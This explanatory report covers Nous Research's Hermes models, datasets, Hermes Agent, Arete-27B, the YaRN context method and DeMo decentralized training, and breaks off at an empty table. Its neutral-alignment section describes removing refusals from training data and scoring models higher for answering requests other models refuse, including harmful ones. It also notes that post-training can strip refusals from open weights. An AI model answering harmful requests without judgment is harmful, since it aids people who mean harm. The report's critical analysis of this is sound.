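# Nous Research's track record and influence on open and decentralized AI

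## Nous Research and the use made of its models, datasets and agent

Nous Research is a US company that develops language models, training methods and agent software and publishes them for anyone to download. It began in 2022 as an online community of open-source AI developers and became a company in 2023. *5.1亿！Hermes开发商被曝新融资，估值冲上百亿* (茄子, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, lists its co-founders as Jeffrey Quesnelle, Karan Malhotra, Ryan Teknium and Shivani Mitra. *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses* (Dina, 2026) reports that the founders set out to counter what the company calls a trend toward centralized, walled-off AI.

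Cryptocurrency investors supplied much of Nous Research's early money. The company raised about $20 million in seed funding by early 2025, then $50 million in April 2025 at a valuation of $1 billion, in a round led by the crypto fund Paradigm. (VentureBeat reported that it raised $65 million that year, which is close to the total of all its rounds up to then.) In October 2026 it raised another $90 million from investors including Nvidia, Microsoft's venture fund M12, Samsung and Y Combinator. The Wall Street Journal put the company's value at $1.5 billion, but Nous Research gave no figure. This round, its largest, will pay for a business version of Hermes Agent, the company's agent software, which can run entirely on other developers' models.

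### How developers build a model, and what counts as use

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a developer has the model predict trillions of tokens and adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce its errors. This produces a base model, which can continue any text but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, the developer trains the base model further on a much smaller set of chosen examples to turn it into an assistant or a reasoning model. If the developer publishes the weights, others can download, run and modify the model within the terms of its license, including by doing their own post-training.

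Pre-training takes far more computation than post-training. Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and commonly estimate the total as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Nous Research trained its largest Hermes 4 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 56 billion tokens, using about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Meta had already used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pre-train the base model, about 280 times as much.

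"Use" of this work can mean several things. Download and clone counts record how often files were copied. A test server may copy the same files hundreds of times, and one copy may serve a whole company, so these counts give neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of users. Derivative models, made by training or compressing a published model, are evidence that somebody worked with it, though many are simple repackagings. For example, an account called genevaquant hosts a copy of Nous Research's *Hermes 4.3 36B* with the original description. Reuse of a dataset is better evidence of influence, but it becomes visible only when the second developer discloses it. Adoption of a format shows that other engineers found it useful, though they can adopt it without ever running a model from the company that devised it. Token counts measure activity, and inefficient software raises them. Most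 readers would take "users" to mean people who return to a product week after week, and the clone and token figures in circulation for Nous Research don't count those people.

### The Hermes models

Hermes is Nous Research's main line of language models. The oldest Hermes model in the company's release list is a fine-tune of Meta's Llama 2, and each later generation also starts from another company's base model.

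| Hermes model | Base model | Developer of the base |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes (2023) | Llama 2 | Meta |
| Hermes on Yi | Yi | 01.AI |
| Hermes 3 8B, 70B and 405B (2024) | Llama 3.1 | Meta |
| Hermes 4 70B and 405B (2025) | Llama 3.1 | Meta |
| Hermes 4 14B (2025) | Qwen3 14B | Alibaba |
| Hermes 4.3 36B | Seed 36B | ByteDance |

Nous Research's main contribution is its post-training data. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024) describes a dataset of 390 million tokens. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dataset had grown about fiftyfold, to 19 billion tokens in about five million samples. Much of the growth came from reasoning samples, in which the model works through a problem at length before it answers.

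Two programs, DataForge and Atropos, generated most of that data. DataForge takes a passage from a web corpus, rewrites it as another kind of document (a Wikipedia article might become a rap song), composes an instruction inspired by the result, and has a model answer it. A second model grades the answer, with different weights to avoid the bias of a model grading its own writing. DataForge retries until the answer passes, and discards the sample if it reaches a limit first. Atropos has models attempt tasks that a computer can check, such as writing code to a specification, and keeps only the successes. Nous Research published Atropos and its task environments as open source. The largest training run then took 71,616 hours of processor time on Nvidia's B200 chips, or about two weeks on 192 chips.

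With reasoning switched on, Hermes 4 405B scored 81.9% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 86.5% for DeepSeek's R1 and 40.8% for Cogito 405B, another developer's model of the same size. The report's mathematics tables include only open-weight models, although VentureBeat's headline said Hermes 4 beat ChatGPT and Claude at mathematics.

The 14B model allows a cleaner comparison because Nous Research and Alibaba both post-trained the same Qwen3 base. Alibaba's version scored higher on 15 of the 18 benchmarks that Teknium and colleagues ran in reasoning mode, often by a lot: 77.5% against 55.4% on AIME 2024, and 61.2% against 42.5% on a coding test. Hermes scored higher on one reasoning benchmark, a test of emotional intelligence, and willingness to answer. Hermes 3 and Meta's own assistant were more evenly matched at 405B, with Hermes scoring higher on nine of 17 tests and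 lower on eight. People who choose Hermes over the original developer's version therefore probably don't choose it for raw ability.

No Nous Research model was in the top ten of OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* in the week to December 7, 2026, when the tenth-placed model handled 3.72 trillion tokens. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests from apps to hundreds of models and publishes how many tokens each one handles. The ranking doesn't count people who run Hermes on their own hardware, which is a major reason to release open weights, but it does rule out a mass following among developers who rent their models through OpenRouter.

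### Neutral alignment and the refusal test

Unlike most other models, Hermes is meant to follow the user and the system prompt (the standing instructions that an app gives a model) exactly, without moral judgments of its own. Nous Research calls the Hermes models "neutrally aligned". To produce this behavior, the company removed refusals from the Hermes 3 training data. The largest Hermes 3 model takes its character so completely from the system prompt that it does not always behave as an assistant when the prompt is empty.

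Teknium and colleagues built RefusalBench to measure the effect in Hermes 4. They listed 32 categories of request that leading models usually refuse, wrote 166 prompts by hand to cover them, and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 decide whether each answer was a refusal. A higher score means fewer refusals. Hermes 4 405B scored 57.1 with reasoning on and 43.2 with it off. Grok 4 scored 51.3, GPT-4o 17.7, Claude Sonnet 4 17 and GPT-5 11.3.

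The score counts harmless and harmful compliance equally, though most people would want to separate them. A model gains as many points for helping with a real murder as for helping a novelist write a fictional one, because the judge looked for refusals and did not grade the harm in the answers. Nous Research does not regard every refusal as a fault, since it reversed the scoring in three of the 32 categories (harm to minors, exploitation and trafficking, and suicide and self-harm) to reward the model for refusing.

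That choice sits uneasily with the company's general argument. A model that answers nearly anything will also answer people who mean harm, and nobody can recall weights once they are public. The reply in the Hermes 3 report is that a language model can do very little by itself. Agency comes from the systems that people build around it, so guardrails belong in those systems, and putting them in the model cuts off lines of thought in advance: "there is no such thing as latent thoughtcrime," as Teknium and colleagues put it. The company also holds that transparency and user control are better than corporate gatekeeping. (The blunter line that guardrails are "annoying as hell," which VentureBeat used in a subheading, came from Tommy Shaughnessy, an investor in the company.)

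The argument works well for a bank or hospital that deploys Hermes behind its own filters. It works less well for someone who downloads the weights to misuse them, because that person also builds the system and will leave the guardrails out. Refusals built into an open-weight model wouldn't stop a determined, skilled person either, since more post-training can remove them, but they do deter casual users. How much weight the objection deserves therefore depends on whether one is more worried about skilled misusers or casual ones.

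### Datasets and the tool-call format

The company's data has been used more widely than its models. In 2023 Teknium released OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of about a million mostly machine-written instructions and answers. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) included samples from it among the examples of good text used to train a small classifier, which then selected pages from a vast crawl of the web. The resulting corpus, DCLM, became a standard resource for pre-training, and Nous Research itself drew seed passages for Hermes 4 from it.

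A second export is the Hermes format for tool calls, the requests a model writes when it needs a tool such as a calculator or a search engine. Ordinary software has to recognize these requests in the middle of the model's prose, so the format marks them with tags. It lists the available tools in JSON, a common notation for structured data, between one pair of tags. The model writes each request between a second pair, and the software returns the result between a third. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, includes a reader for tool calls named "hermes," and Alibaba's documentation recommends Hermes-style tool calls for Qwen3. Far more people run Qwen than Hermes, so a developer may well rely on the format every day without having used a Nous Research model. This adoption is harder to attribute to marketing than any other evidence on the Hermes line, because engineers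 at a larger competitor had no reason to follow the convention except that it worked.

### Hermes Agent

Nous Research's recent fame comes from Hermes Agent, a program it released in February 2026 under the permissive MIT license. The program runs on the user's own computer or server and uses a language model to do tasks such as browsing the web, running commands and sending scheduled reports. It keeps a memory between sessions, saves reusable "skills" after solving a problem, and accepts instructions through Telegram, Slack, WhatsApp or email.

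Nous Research says people have cloned its agent more than 24 million times, and estimates internally that the agent drives about 2.5% of all the tokens that language models process worldwide. The Wall Street Journal reported more than 22 million downloads, which is consistent with the clone count but also measures only copies.

OpenRouter's rankings provide an outside check on Hermes Agent's use. Among apps that let OpenRouter track them, Hermes Agent ranked first with 52.9 trillion tokens, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with 46.6 trillion. In a separate list of personal agents, Hermes Agent had 1.75 trillion tokens and its best-known rival, OpenClaw, had 0.49 trillion. The lists give no time spans, but 52.9 is almost exactly thirty times 1.75, so the larger figure is probably a month's traffic and the smaller a day's. OpenRouter as a whole handled 790 trillion tokens in October 2026, according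 to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026), and 210 trillion in the week to November 22, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). If the lists date from the same autumn, Hermes Agent accounts for about 6 or 7% of OpenRouter's traffic, a remarkable share for a program less than a year old from a company of this size.

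The agent's 52.9 trillion tokens a month on OpenRouter do not confirm the estimate that it accounts for 2.5% of world use. For that amount to be 2.5% of the total, the whole world would have to process only about 2,100 trillion tokens a month, less than three times what passes through OpenRouter alone. The real total is almost certainly much higher, because so much traffic goes straight to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The estimate could still be right if most of the agent's users bypass OpenRouter by connecting directly to a model provider or subscribing to Nous Research's own Portal. Only Nous Research could know how many do.

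Tokens are also a poor measure of work done. *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported complaints from some users that Hermes Agent needs more tokens than OpenClaw. *Hermes Agent*, a page from Amplifying, a service that looks for code written by AI agents on public GitHub, reports "no signal we can detect yet" for the agent. This may mean little, because a personal assistant that sorts email leaves no trace on GitHub, and the tracker cannot detect an agent that does not sign its code. But it leaves token counts as the main outside evidence that the agent does anything useful, and they are not enough to establish that.

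None of this traffic has to involve a Hermes model, despite the shared name. The agent's owner can choose from several hundred models. SuanNi's *Hermes Agent Overtakes OpenClaw to Lead Global Token Consumption* reports that the five models the agent called most often in one month of 2026 came from Xiaomi, MiniMax, Nvidia, StepFun and Tencent. The 52.9 trillion tokens that OpenRouter credits to Hermes Agent are text that models like these processed at the agent's request. The figure is evidence of demand for the company's software, but hardly any evidence of demand for the language models it trains.

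The agent also changes the company's position on safety. In 2024 Nous Research could say that guardrails were a matter for whoever built the system around its models, but now it builds such a system itself. Its product page, *Hermes Agent*, advertises sandboxes, which are sealed-off environments where the agent runs its commands. These protect the owner's computer from the agent's mistakes but do much less to protect third parties from an owner with bad intentions.

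### Arete-27B and other companies' base models

In November 2026 Nous Research released Arete-27B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B that it had post-trained "to reinforce Western values". The company considered Qwen3.8-27B the best model that would run on local hardware, but on politically sensitive subjects the model often refused, deflected or gave the Chinese government's account.

To measure the change, the company wrote a test of 803 prompts on seven subjects, among them freedom of expression, surveillance, democracy and the environment. Each prompt came with two to four facts from a dated source article. xAI's Grok 4.7 acted as judge without knowing which model had written an answer. It marked each fact as stated, missed or contradicted, and it could record propaganda only by quoting a phrase in which the answer adopted the official Chinese line as its own. An answer that merely reported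 the line ("the Party describes this as…") did not count. The fact score runs from 0 to 5, and a single contradicted fact brings it to 0. Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) gives these results, all with the models' reasoning mode off in the last four rows:

| Model | Fact score (0–5) | Answers with any propaganda |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 3.65 | 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.58 | 0.5% |
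| Arete-27B | 2.98 | 0.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 3.10 | 15% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.39 | 16% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.32 | 22% |

The number of propaganda answers fell from about 177 out of 803 to about seven. The same judge applied the same rules to both models, so a difference this large is very unlikely to be noise. Post-training brought a Chinese model to about the level of European and American ones on this measure. The gain in facts stated was smaller, and the post-trained model still stated fewer than GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that Nous Research had not modified.

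Nous Research wrote the test's prompts, chose the source articles, set the rubric and trained the model to do well on this kind of question. It removed training prompts that overlapped with the test, which prevents memorization, but the model still has an advantage from practicing on similar questions from the same company. The company checked the judge against human grades on only 25 prompts, and revised the rubric three times on those same prompts until agreement improved. The sources were all in English. Most important, the test measures only Chinese government propaganda. A model that repeated the US government's official line on every subject could score zero, so the 0.9% is evidence that Arete-27B has lost its Chinese bias, but not that it is free of an American one. Nous Research did publish the prompts, the judge's instructions and the grading scripts, so others can rerun the test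 with a different judge or extend it to other governments. The company also says that it has not fixed every behavior connected with the model's original viewpoint.

Arete-27B is hard to reconcile with neutral alignment because it was trained to reinforce Western values. The company defends the model by arguing that the leading labs share much the same worldview and that open weights allow others to build models with different ones. That position is coherent, but it differs from the promise that the user alone decides.

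The project also shows how much Nous Research depends on other companies. It could correct Qwen's politics only because Alibaba had paid for the pre-training and released the weights for free, and the announcement thanks Alibaba for that. Hermes 4 14B, Hermes 4.3 and Arete-27B all start from Chinese base models, while the two largest Hermes 4 models still use weights that Meta published in 2024. Nous Research also used other companies' models in post-training. DeepSeek's R1 generated reasoning traces for Hermes 4, and Inkling, a model from the American company Thinking Machines, served as the teacher for Arete-27B. Nous Research decides how its models behave, but Meta, Alibaba and ByteDance decide how capable the base models are and whether to release new ones. To end this dependence, the company would have to pre-train a competitive base model itself, which is the purpose of its decentralized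 training network, Psyche.

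## YaRN, its method for longer context windows, and who adopted it

YaRN is probably Nous Research's most influential work. It lets a language model handle much longer texts than those it trained on. The method comes from *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023), which appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2024. A model's context window is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that it can take into account at once. Llama 2 had a window of 4,096 tokens, enough for a long article but not for a book or a software project. Developers do most of their pre-training on short texts because the computation needed to compare every token with every other grows with the square of the length, and YaRN lets them lengthen the window afterward.

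### Why a model fails on longer texts

A language model computes two lists of numbers for each token, a query and a key. It multiplies one token's query with an earlier token's key to get a score, and a higher score means that the later token draws more information from the earlier one. These scores would ignore word order without some record of position. Most open-weight models record position with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. As a result, the positions of two tokens affect their score only through the distance between them.

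Each pair rotates at its own speed. If the query has D numbers, pair d turns by b^(−2d/D) radians per token, where b, the base, was originally 10,000. The wavelength, meaning the number of tokens that the pair needs for a full turn, is therefore:

λ = 2π × b^(2d/D)

Llama 2 splits each query of 128 numbers into 64 pairs, numbered 0 to 63. Pair 0 completes a turn about every six tokens and pair 63 about every 54,000. In a training text of 4,096 tokens, pair 0 turns 652 times, so the model trains on every angle, but pair 63 turns only 27 degrees. In a text of 65,536 tokens, pair 63 would turn through a full circle, and almost all of those angles would be new to the model. The *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025) gives distances between tokens that did not occur in training as the main reason why models break down on long inputs.

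In 2023, researchers at Meta and an independent developer called kaiokendev separately proposed position interpolation, a simple remedy that divides every position by s, the ratio of the new context length to the old one. With s = 16, the model treats position 65,536 as position 4,096, and every angle falls back into the trained range. (One formula in the YaRN paper multiplies by s, but its appendix correctly divides.) However, this also slows the fast pairs, which didn't need it. In pair 0, the angle between neighboring tokens shrinks from 57 degrees to less than four, so the model has more trouble telling the order of nearby words. Peng and colleagues report that models fine-tuned this way began to degrade beyond about s = 8.

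A second remedy is to raise the base b, which slows the slowest pairs most and leaves the fastest unchanged. But some pairs still end up slightly outside the trained range, and engineers must find a good base by trial and error.

### How YaRN works

YaRN treats each pair according to how many full turns it makes within the original training length. Peng and colleagues chose two thresholds for Llama models by experiment, 32 turns and one turn. For Llama 2 with s = 16, which extends the window from 4,096 to 65,536 tokens, their formulas give:

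| Pairs | Full turns in 4,096 tokens | New speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 652 down to 36.7 | Unchanged |
| 21–45 | 31.7 down to 1.004 | A blend of the old speed and one sixteenth of it |
| 46–63 | 0.87 down to 0.08 | One sixteenth of the old speed |

The fast pairs still encode local order precisely, and the slow ones never rotate to an angle outside the range covered in training. For a pair that makes r turns, with r between the thresholds, the old speed's share of the blend is (r − 1)/31. Pair 30 makes 8.7 turns, so its share is about a quarter, and its new speed is about 30% of the old one.

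YaRN also adjusts the attention scores, because attention tends to spread across too many tokens in a long text. It multiplies both queries and keys by 0.1 ln(s) + 1, or about 1.28 when s = 16. This increases the scores by a factor of 1.28 squared, or about 1.63, and concentrates attention on the best matches. Peng and colleagues found the formula empirically by fitting it to LLaMA models of four sizes, and found that it also suited Llama 2. For Mistral 7B, however, EleutherAI, an open research group that published an explanation of YaRN, gives 0.07 instead of 0.1.

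YaRN changes only the table of rotations that software computes in advance, so the model runs as fast as before and engineers don't have to rewrite the heavily optimized attention code. They can turn it on with a few lines in a configuration file, which surely helped it spread.

### What the 2023 experiments found

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on books for 400 steps to reach 64K tokens (K here means 1,024), then for another 200 steps to reach 128K. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. On ten long documents, the 7B model's perplexity fell from 3.56 with 8K tokens of context to 2.37 with 128K, so the extra context improved its predictions. None of the training texts was longer than 64K, so the model handled twice the length it was trained on. The extension took a total of 384 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips, which a small group could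 afford.

In a direct comparison on Llama 2 7B, YaRN reached a perplexity of 3.35 at 8K after 400 training steps, while position interpolation reached 3.34 after 1,000. YaRN therefore used 2.5 times fewer steps and tokens in this comparison, short of the tenfold saving in tokens claimed in the abstract.

Another test shows which part of YaRN does the work. Peng and colleagues stretched the original LLaMA 7B by a factor of 16, to 32K, and measured perplexity at that length:

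| Method | No fine-tuning | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Position interpolation | Above 100 | 3.57 |
| Raised base | Above 10 | 8.49 |
| YaRN without the attention factor | Above 10 | 2.81 |
| Full YaRN | 3.45 | 2.77 |

After fine-tuning, nearly all of the gain over position interpolation comes from treating fast and slow pairs differently. Without fine-tuning, the model also needs the attention factor to work.

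Extending Llama 2's context window to 128K tokens lowered its performance on short tasks. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the 7B model's score fell from 43.8 to 41.7 and the 13B model's from 55.8 to 51.9. Peng and colleagues describe the losses as minimal, which is fair for the 7B model but understates the 13B model's drop.

### Who adopted it

Some developers apply YaRN late in training, so that the model adapts to the new rotations before release. Others train without it and offer it as a setting that users can switch on when they run the model.

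| Model | Use of YaRN | Extension |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | In training | 4K to 128K |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | In training | 4K to 128K |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Built in, stage not given | To 128K |
| OLMo 3 (2025) | Built in | 8K to 64K |
| Mellum 2 (2026) | In training | 8K to 128K |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Built in, probably used in training | 64K to 1M |
| Qwen3 (2025) | At run time only | 32K to 128K |
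| Qwen3.5 (2026) | At run time only | 256K to 1M |
| A.X K2 (2026) | Only beyond its trained 128K | Not applicable |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | None | Trained directly to 1M |

DeepSeek adopted the method early. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describe the same YaRN settings as DeepSeek-V2, with thresholds of 32 and 1, the same attention formula, and s = 40. After pre-training V3, DeepSeek ran 1,000 steps on 32K texts and 1,000 on 128K texts. The batch sizes imply about 126 billion tokens, roughly fifty times what Peng and colleagues used to reach the same length. Their paper's main selling point was how little training YaRN needed, but that can't have been DeepSeek's main reason for using it.

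The Chinese company Moonshot AI used YaRN to extend Kimi K2's context window from 4,096 tokens to 128K, according to a reader's summary under swyx's Hacker News post *Kimi-K2 Tech Report*. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from SK Telecom of South Korea, groups Kimi K2 with DeepSeek as models with a single fixed stretching factor, chosen because it speeds up training.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company used YaRN to extend the context windows of its two open-weight models to 131,072 tokens. Half of the attention layers cover only the most recent 128 tokens, and OpenAI applied YaRN to the other half. The card's description of the architecture doesn't give the context length before the extension or the amount of long-text training. Even so, OpenAI has the money and researchers to develop its own method, so its choice of YaRN is strong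 evidence that the method works.

Alibaba's use is more limited. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the company trained Qwen3 on up to 32K tokens by raising the base from 10,000 to 1,000,000. It uses YaRN only at run time, along with Dual Chunk Attention, which cuts a text into chunks and renumbers positions so that no distance exceeds the trained range. Together they quadruple the window. Inputs of up to 32K tokens don't need YaRN, and running it with a fixed factor s can slightly worsen results on short texts, because the model uses stretched rotations where it doesn't need them. Software can avoid this by recomputing s as the text grows.

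Among the models of 2026, Mellum 2 offers the best evidence on whether YaRN is still worth using. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev et al., 2026) describes how JetBrains, which makes programming tools, compared YaRN, a raised base and no change when extending the model's context window. On RULER, a set of artificial long-text tasks, YaRN scored 0.64 at 64K tokens, a raised base 0.52 and no change 0.33. JetBrains applied the raised base to every layer but YaRN only to the layers that attend to the whole text, so part of YaRN's lead may come from leaving the short-range layers alone. JetBrains took the idea of changing only the whole-text layers from Google's Gemma 3, which used position interpolation, and from the Allen Institute's OLMo 3. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) lists OLMo 3 as a model with YaRN built in, at a factor of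 eight.

DeepSeek-V4 takes YaRN furthest. It stretches a 65,536-token window 16 times, to 1,048,576 tokens, according to its configuration file as recorded by SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm. DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes training lengths that rose from 4K to 16K, 64K and finally 1M, so the model very likely trained with the stretched rotations. YaRN is a small part of what makes this window practical. DeepSeek also compresses the stored keys and values, which YaRN doesn't do, and this cuts the memory they need at a million tokens to about 2% of what a common design needs.

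*CNNSum* (2024), a benchmark for summarizing Chinese novels, describes the change to RoPE in Meta's Llama 3.1 as "YaRN-like". The largest Hermes models are built on Llama 3.1, so they may use a version of Nous Research's own method that came through Meta.

### Rival methods and models that need no extension

Raising the base is the most common alternative to YaRN. 01.AI used it for the long versions of Yi, and Alibaba used it for Qwen. SK Telecom trained A.X K2 this way on texts of up to 128K tokens, reasoning that a model should learn long distances directly instead of having its rotations stretched afterward.

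Microsoft's LongRoPE replaces YaRN's fixed thresholds with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates to find a separate stretching factor for each pair. In the online explainer *rope yarn*, jvoltci credits LongRoPE with extending Llama 2 7B's context window from 4K to 2M tokens, far beyond anything in the YaRN paper. The search adds work that YaRN's ready-made formula avoids, and LongRoPE has fewer prominent adopters. The survey *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025) lists the small model MiniCPM3 as one.

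A fixed factor harms short texts if it is large and fails on long texts if it is small, and newer methods address this weakness. *Jet-Long* (2026) keeps the original rotations for nearby tokens and, for distant ones, applies a stretch that depends on the current length. It needs no extra training, and the model behaves exactly as the original does on short inputs.

A more serious threat to YaRN is that some models no longer use RoPE. Moonshot AI, which relied on YaRN for Kimi K2, left position encoding out of Kimi K3 entirely. Of K3's 93 layers, 69 process the text in sequence and update a fixed-size memory, so word order is implicit in the order of the updates. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls K3 the first frontier-level model to use no position encoding anywhere. Moonshot AI trained it in stages from 8K to 1M tokens, and it has no rotations for YaRN to rescale. Upstage's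 Solar Open 2 also reached 1M tokens by adding similar layers, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). If more developers follow, YaRN will become a method for older models, though DeepSeek-V4 shows that this hasn't happened yet.

### Whether a long window means good use of long texts

A model can accept a million tokens and still use them badly. The YaRN paper tested retrieval with a passkey task, in which a model must find a five-digit number in a mass of meaningless text. Both 128K models averaged 99.4%. This test is easy because the number looks nothing like the text around it and the model only has to copy it. DeepSeek's evidence for V3's long window is a similar "needle in a haystack" test. Such tests rule out a complete failure at long range, but they don't measure whether a model can do harder tasks, such as checking whether clause 12 of a contract contradicts clause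 340.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that perplexity is not a sufficient measure either. Code Llama 13B, a Meta model with a raised RoPE base, predicted text less well beyond 100K tokens but still retrieved the passkey at 128K. YaRN lets a model process distant positions, but the model's ability to combine facts from them depends much more on its size and on the long texts in its training data.

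### How much of the credit belongs to Nous Research

YaRN builds on RoPE, which Jianlin Su and colleagues devised, and on the idea of squeezing positions into the trained range, which came from Meta and kaiokendev. Most of the later improvements came from two of the paper's authors, Bowen Peng and Nous Research co-founder Jeffrey Quesnelle, both of whom it lists under Nous Research. Peng, under the name bloc97, proposed the raised base on Reddit and the separate treatment of fast and slow pairs in a contribution to Quesnelle's code on GitHub. Quesnelle proposed recomputing s as the text grows. The other two authors were Honglu Fan, of EleutherAI and the University of Geneva, and Enrico Shippole, for whom the paper gives no affiliation.

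Peng's earlier Reddit posts may have had an influence that isn't captured in lists of YaRN's adopters. Peng and colleagues point out that Code Llama's raised base is the technique from those posts under another name, and Alibaba and SK Telecom later used it too. Peng and colleagues don't show that Meta took the technique from Reddit, and Meta's engineers could easily have found it themselves, since it only requires changing one number.

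Without YaRN, DeepSeek and OpenAI would probably have used the same technique, raising the base and training on more long texts, and still reached 128K. YaRN gave them a tested formula they could use immediately. It made the greatest difference to people who could not afford to retrain a model, because in the 2023 tests it was the only one of the four methods that still worked at 16 times the original length without fine-tuning.

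## Whether its decentralized training competes with centralized labs

Nous Research has trained large language models on computers in separate data centers, linked by ordinary internet connections. These runs show that the method works, but they are far smaller than those of leading AI companies. The one base model that Nous Research pre-trained at length this way scored lower on standard tests than a much smaller model from 2023.

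### What counts as decentralized, and as competitive

Distributed training spreads one run over several sites that typically belong to one organization, while decentralized training uses computers contributed by many independent owners. In *Decentralized Training Looms*, Long (2024) reserves the term "decentralized training" for networks of consumer-grade machines. Long's company, Pluralis Research, builds such networks. Nous Research's runs have relied mainly on data centers, so they mostly would not meet this stricter definition.

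A decentralized run could compete with a centralized one by producing an equally good model from the same amount of computation, by matching the largest centralized runs in total computation, or by producing a model as capable as the best from centralized labs. Roughly speaking, decentralized training methods now do well on quality for equal computation, but their users remain far behind centralized labs in scale and capability.

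### The bandwidth problem

In the usual method, each worker (a machine or group of machines) holds a full copy of the model and processes different text. It then computes a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction to adjust each parameter. The workers average their gradients before every step so that their copies stay identical.

One gradient for a model with 40 billion parameters takes up 160 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers. The network between servers in a data center carries tens of gigabytes per second, so it can move the gradient in a few seconds. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts typical consumer upload speeds at 60 megabits per second. At that speed, one upload takes about 5.9 hours, and a training run needs many thousands of uploads.

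Nous Research highlights an 85-fold data reduction in its paper on the problem. That would cut the upload to about four minutes, but the company measured the reduction on models of up to about one billion parameters.

Training over the internet also has to cope with machines dropping out. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta's largest Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, even though Meta controlled the whole cluster. In a volunteer network, participants can also leave whenever they like.

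### How DeMo works

Nous Research's solution is Decoupled Momentum Optimization, or DeMo, which Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024), in *DeMo*, designed to send only the most important part of each update. Each training step works as follows:

1. Each worker adds its new gradient G to its own momentum M, a fading sum of its past gradients: M ← βM + G, with β usually 0.999. The workers don't average anything yet, so their momentums drift apart.
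2. The worker cuts its momentum into blocks of 64 × 64 numbers and applies a discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses to compress images. This rewrites each block as a sum of 4,096 wave patterns of different strengths.
3. It selects the k strongest waves in each block, for example 8 of the 4,096.
4. It subtracts some or all of what it selected from its own momentum. Whatever it didn't select stays there and can build up until it is strong enough to send.
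5. The workers exchange their selected waves, average them and reverse the transform. They then move every parameter by a fixed amount, up or down according to the sign of the result.

With the transform, eight waves change nearly all of the 4,096 parameters in a block, whereas eight numbers without it would change only eight. Peng and colleagues found that the transform clearly improved training. The subtraction is also essential, because workers kept sending nearly the same waves without it. Subtracting a fifth of what they sent worked better than subtracting all of it.

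Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes two changes added in DisTrO, the company's wider family of low-communication methods. Workers send only each wave's sign and position, which shrinks the message more than threefold. They also start the next step while the last step's results are still arriving, which avoids idle time but means they apply each update one step later than usual.

Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* claims that DisTrO reduces the data sent during training by 1,000 to 10,000 times. The DeMo paper's most extreme setting, which sends one wave per block, reduces uploads about 700-fold, and sending only signs would raise the reduction to somewhat over 2,000-fold. The lower end of the claim is therefore plausible, but the paper's experiments fall far short of the upper end.

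### What the experiments found

Peng and colleagues trained models of 320 million and 1.18 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. With k = 8, the smaller model's workers uploaded 7.5 megabytes per step instead of 637, the source of the 85-fold figure. The larger model's uploads shrank 44-fold with k = 16 and 88-fold with k = 8. In all three cases, the model scored slightly higher on three simple benchmarks than one trained with AdamW, the standard optimizer.

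These comparisons favor DeMo because AdamW ran with recommended learning rates rather than ones tuned for the test. When Peng and colleagues tuned AdamW thoroughly in a shorter experiment, DeMo did worse than AdamW after the same number of steps. The paper's conclusion that DeMo causes "no noticeable slowdown in convergence" is therefore too strong.

DeMo also saves much less on downloads, since each worker must fetch every other worker's waves. With eight workers and k = 32, a 128-fold saving on uploads becomes a 16-fold saving on downloads. By the same arithmetic, an 85-fold saving on uploads would mean no saving on downloads at about 85 workers. Peng and colleagues accordingly present DeMo as a way to connect a small number of data centers. That is a much more modest goal than Psyche's, which is to use idle hardware all over the world.

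The main alternative to DeMo is DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. DiLoCo reduces how often workers communicate, whereas DeMo reduces how much they send each time. Each DiLoCo worker trains alone for up to 500 steps and then shares the total change in its parameters. Adding workers makes the model worse. According to Epoch AI, going from one worker to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computation, and a simple extrapolation implies that 10,000 workers would need six times as much computation for the same result.

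Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, tested both methods against their own, SparseLoCo. They trained a model of 512 million parameters on 10 billion tokens with eight workers. A lower loss means better predictions, and the last column multiplies the size of each message by the number of exchanges:

| Method | Final loss | Size of each message | Exchanges | Total |
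|---|---|---|---|---|
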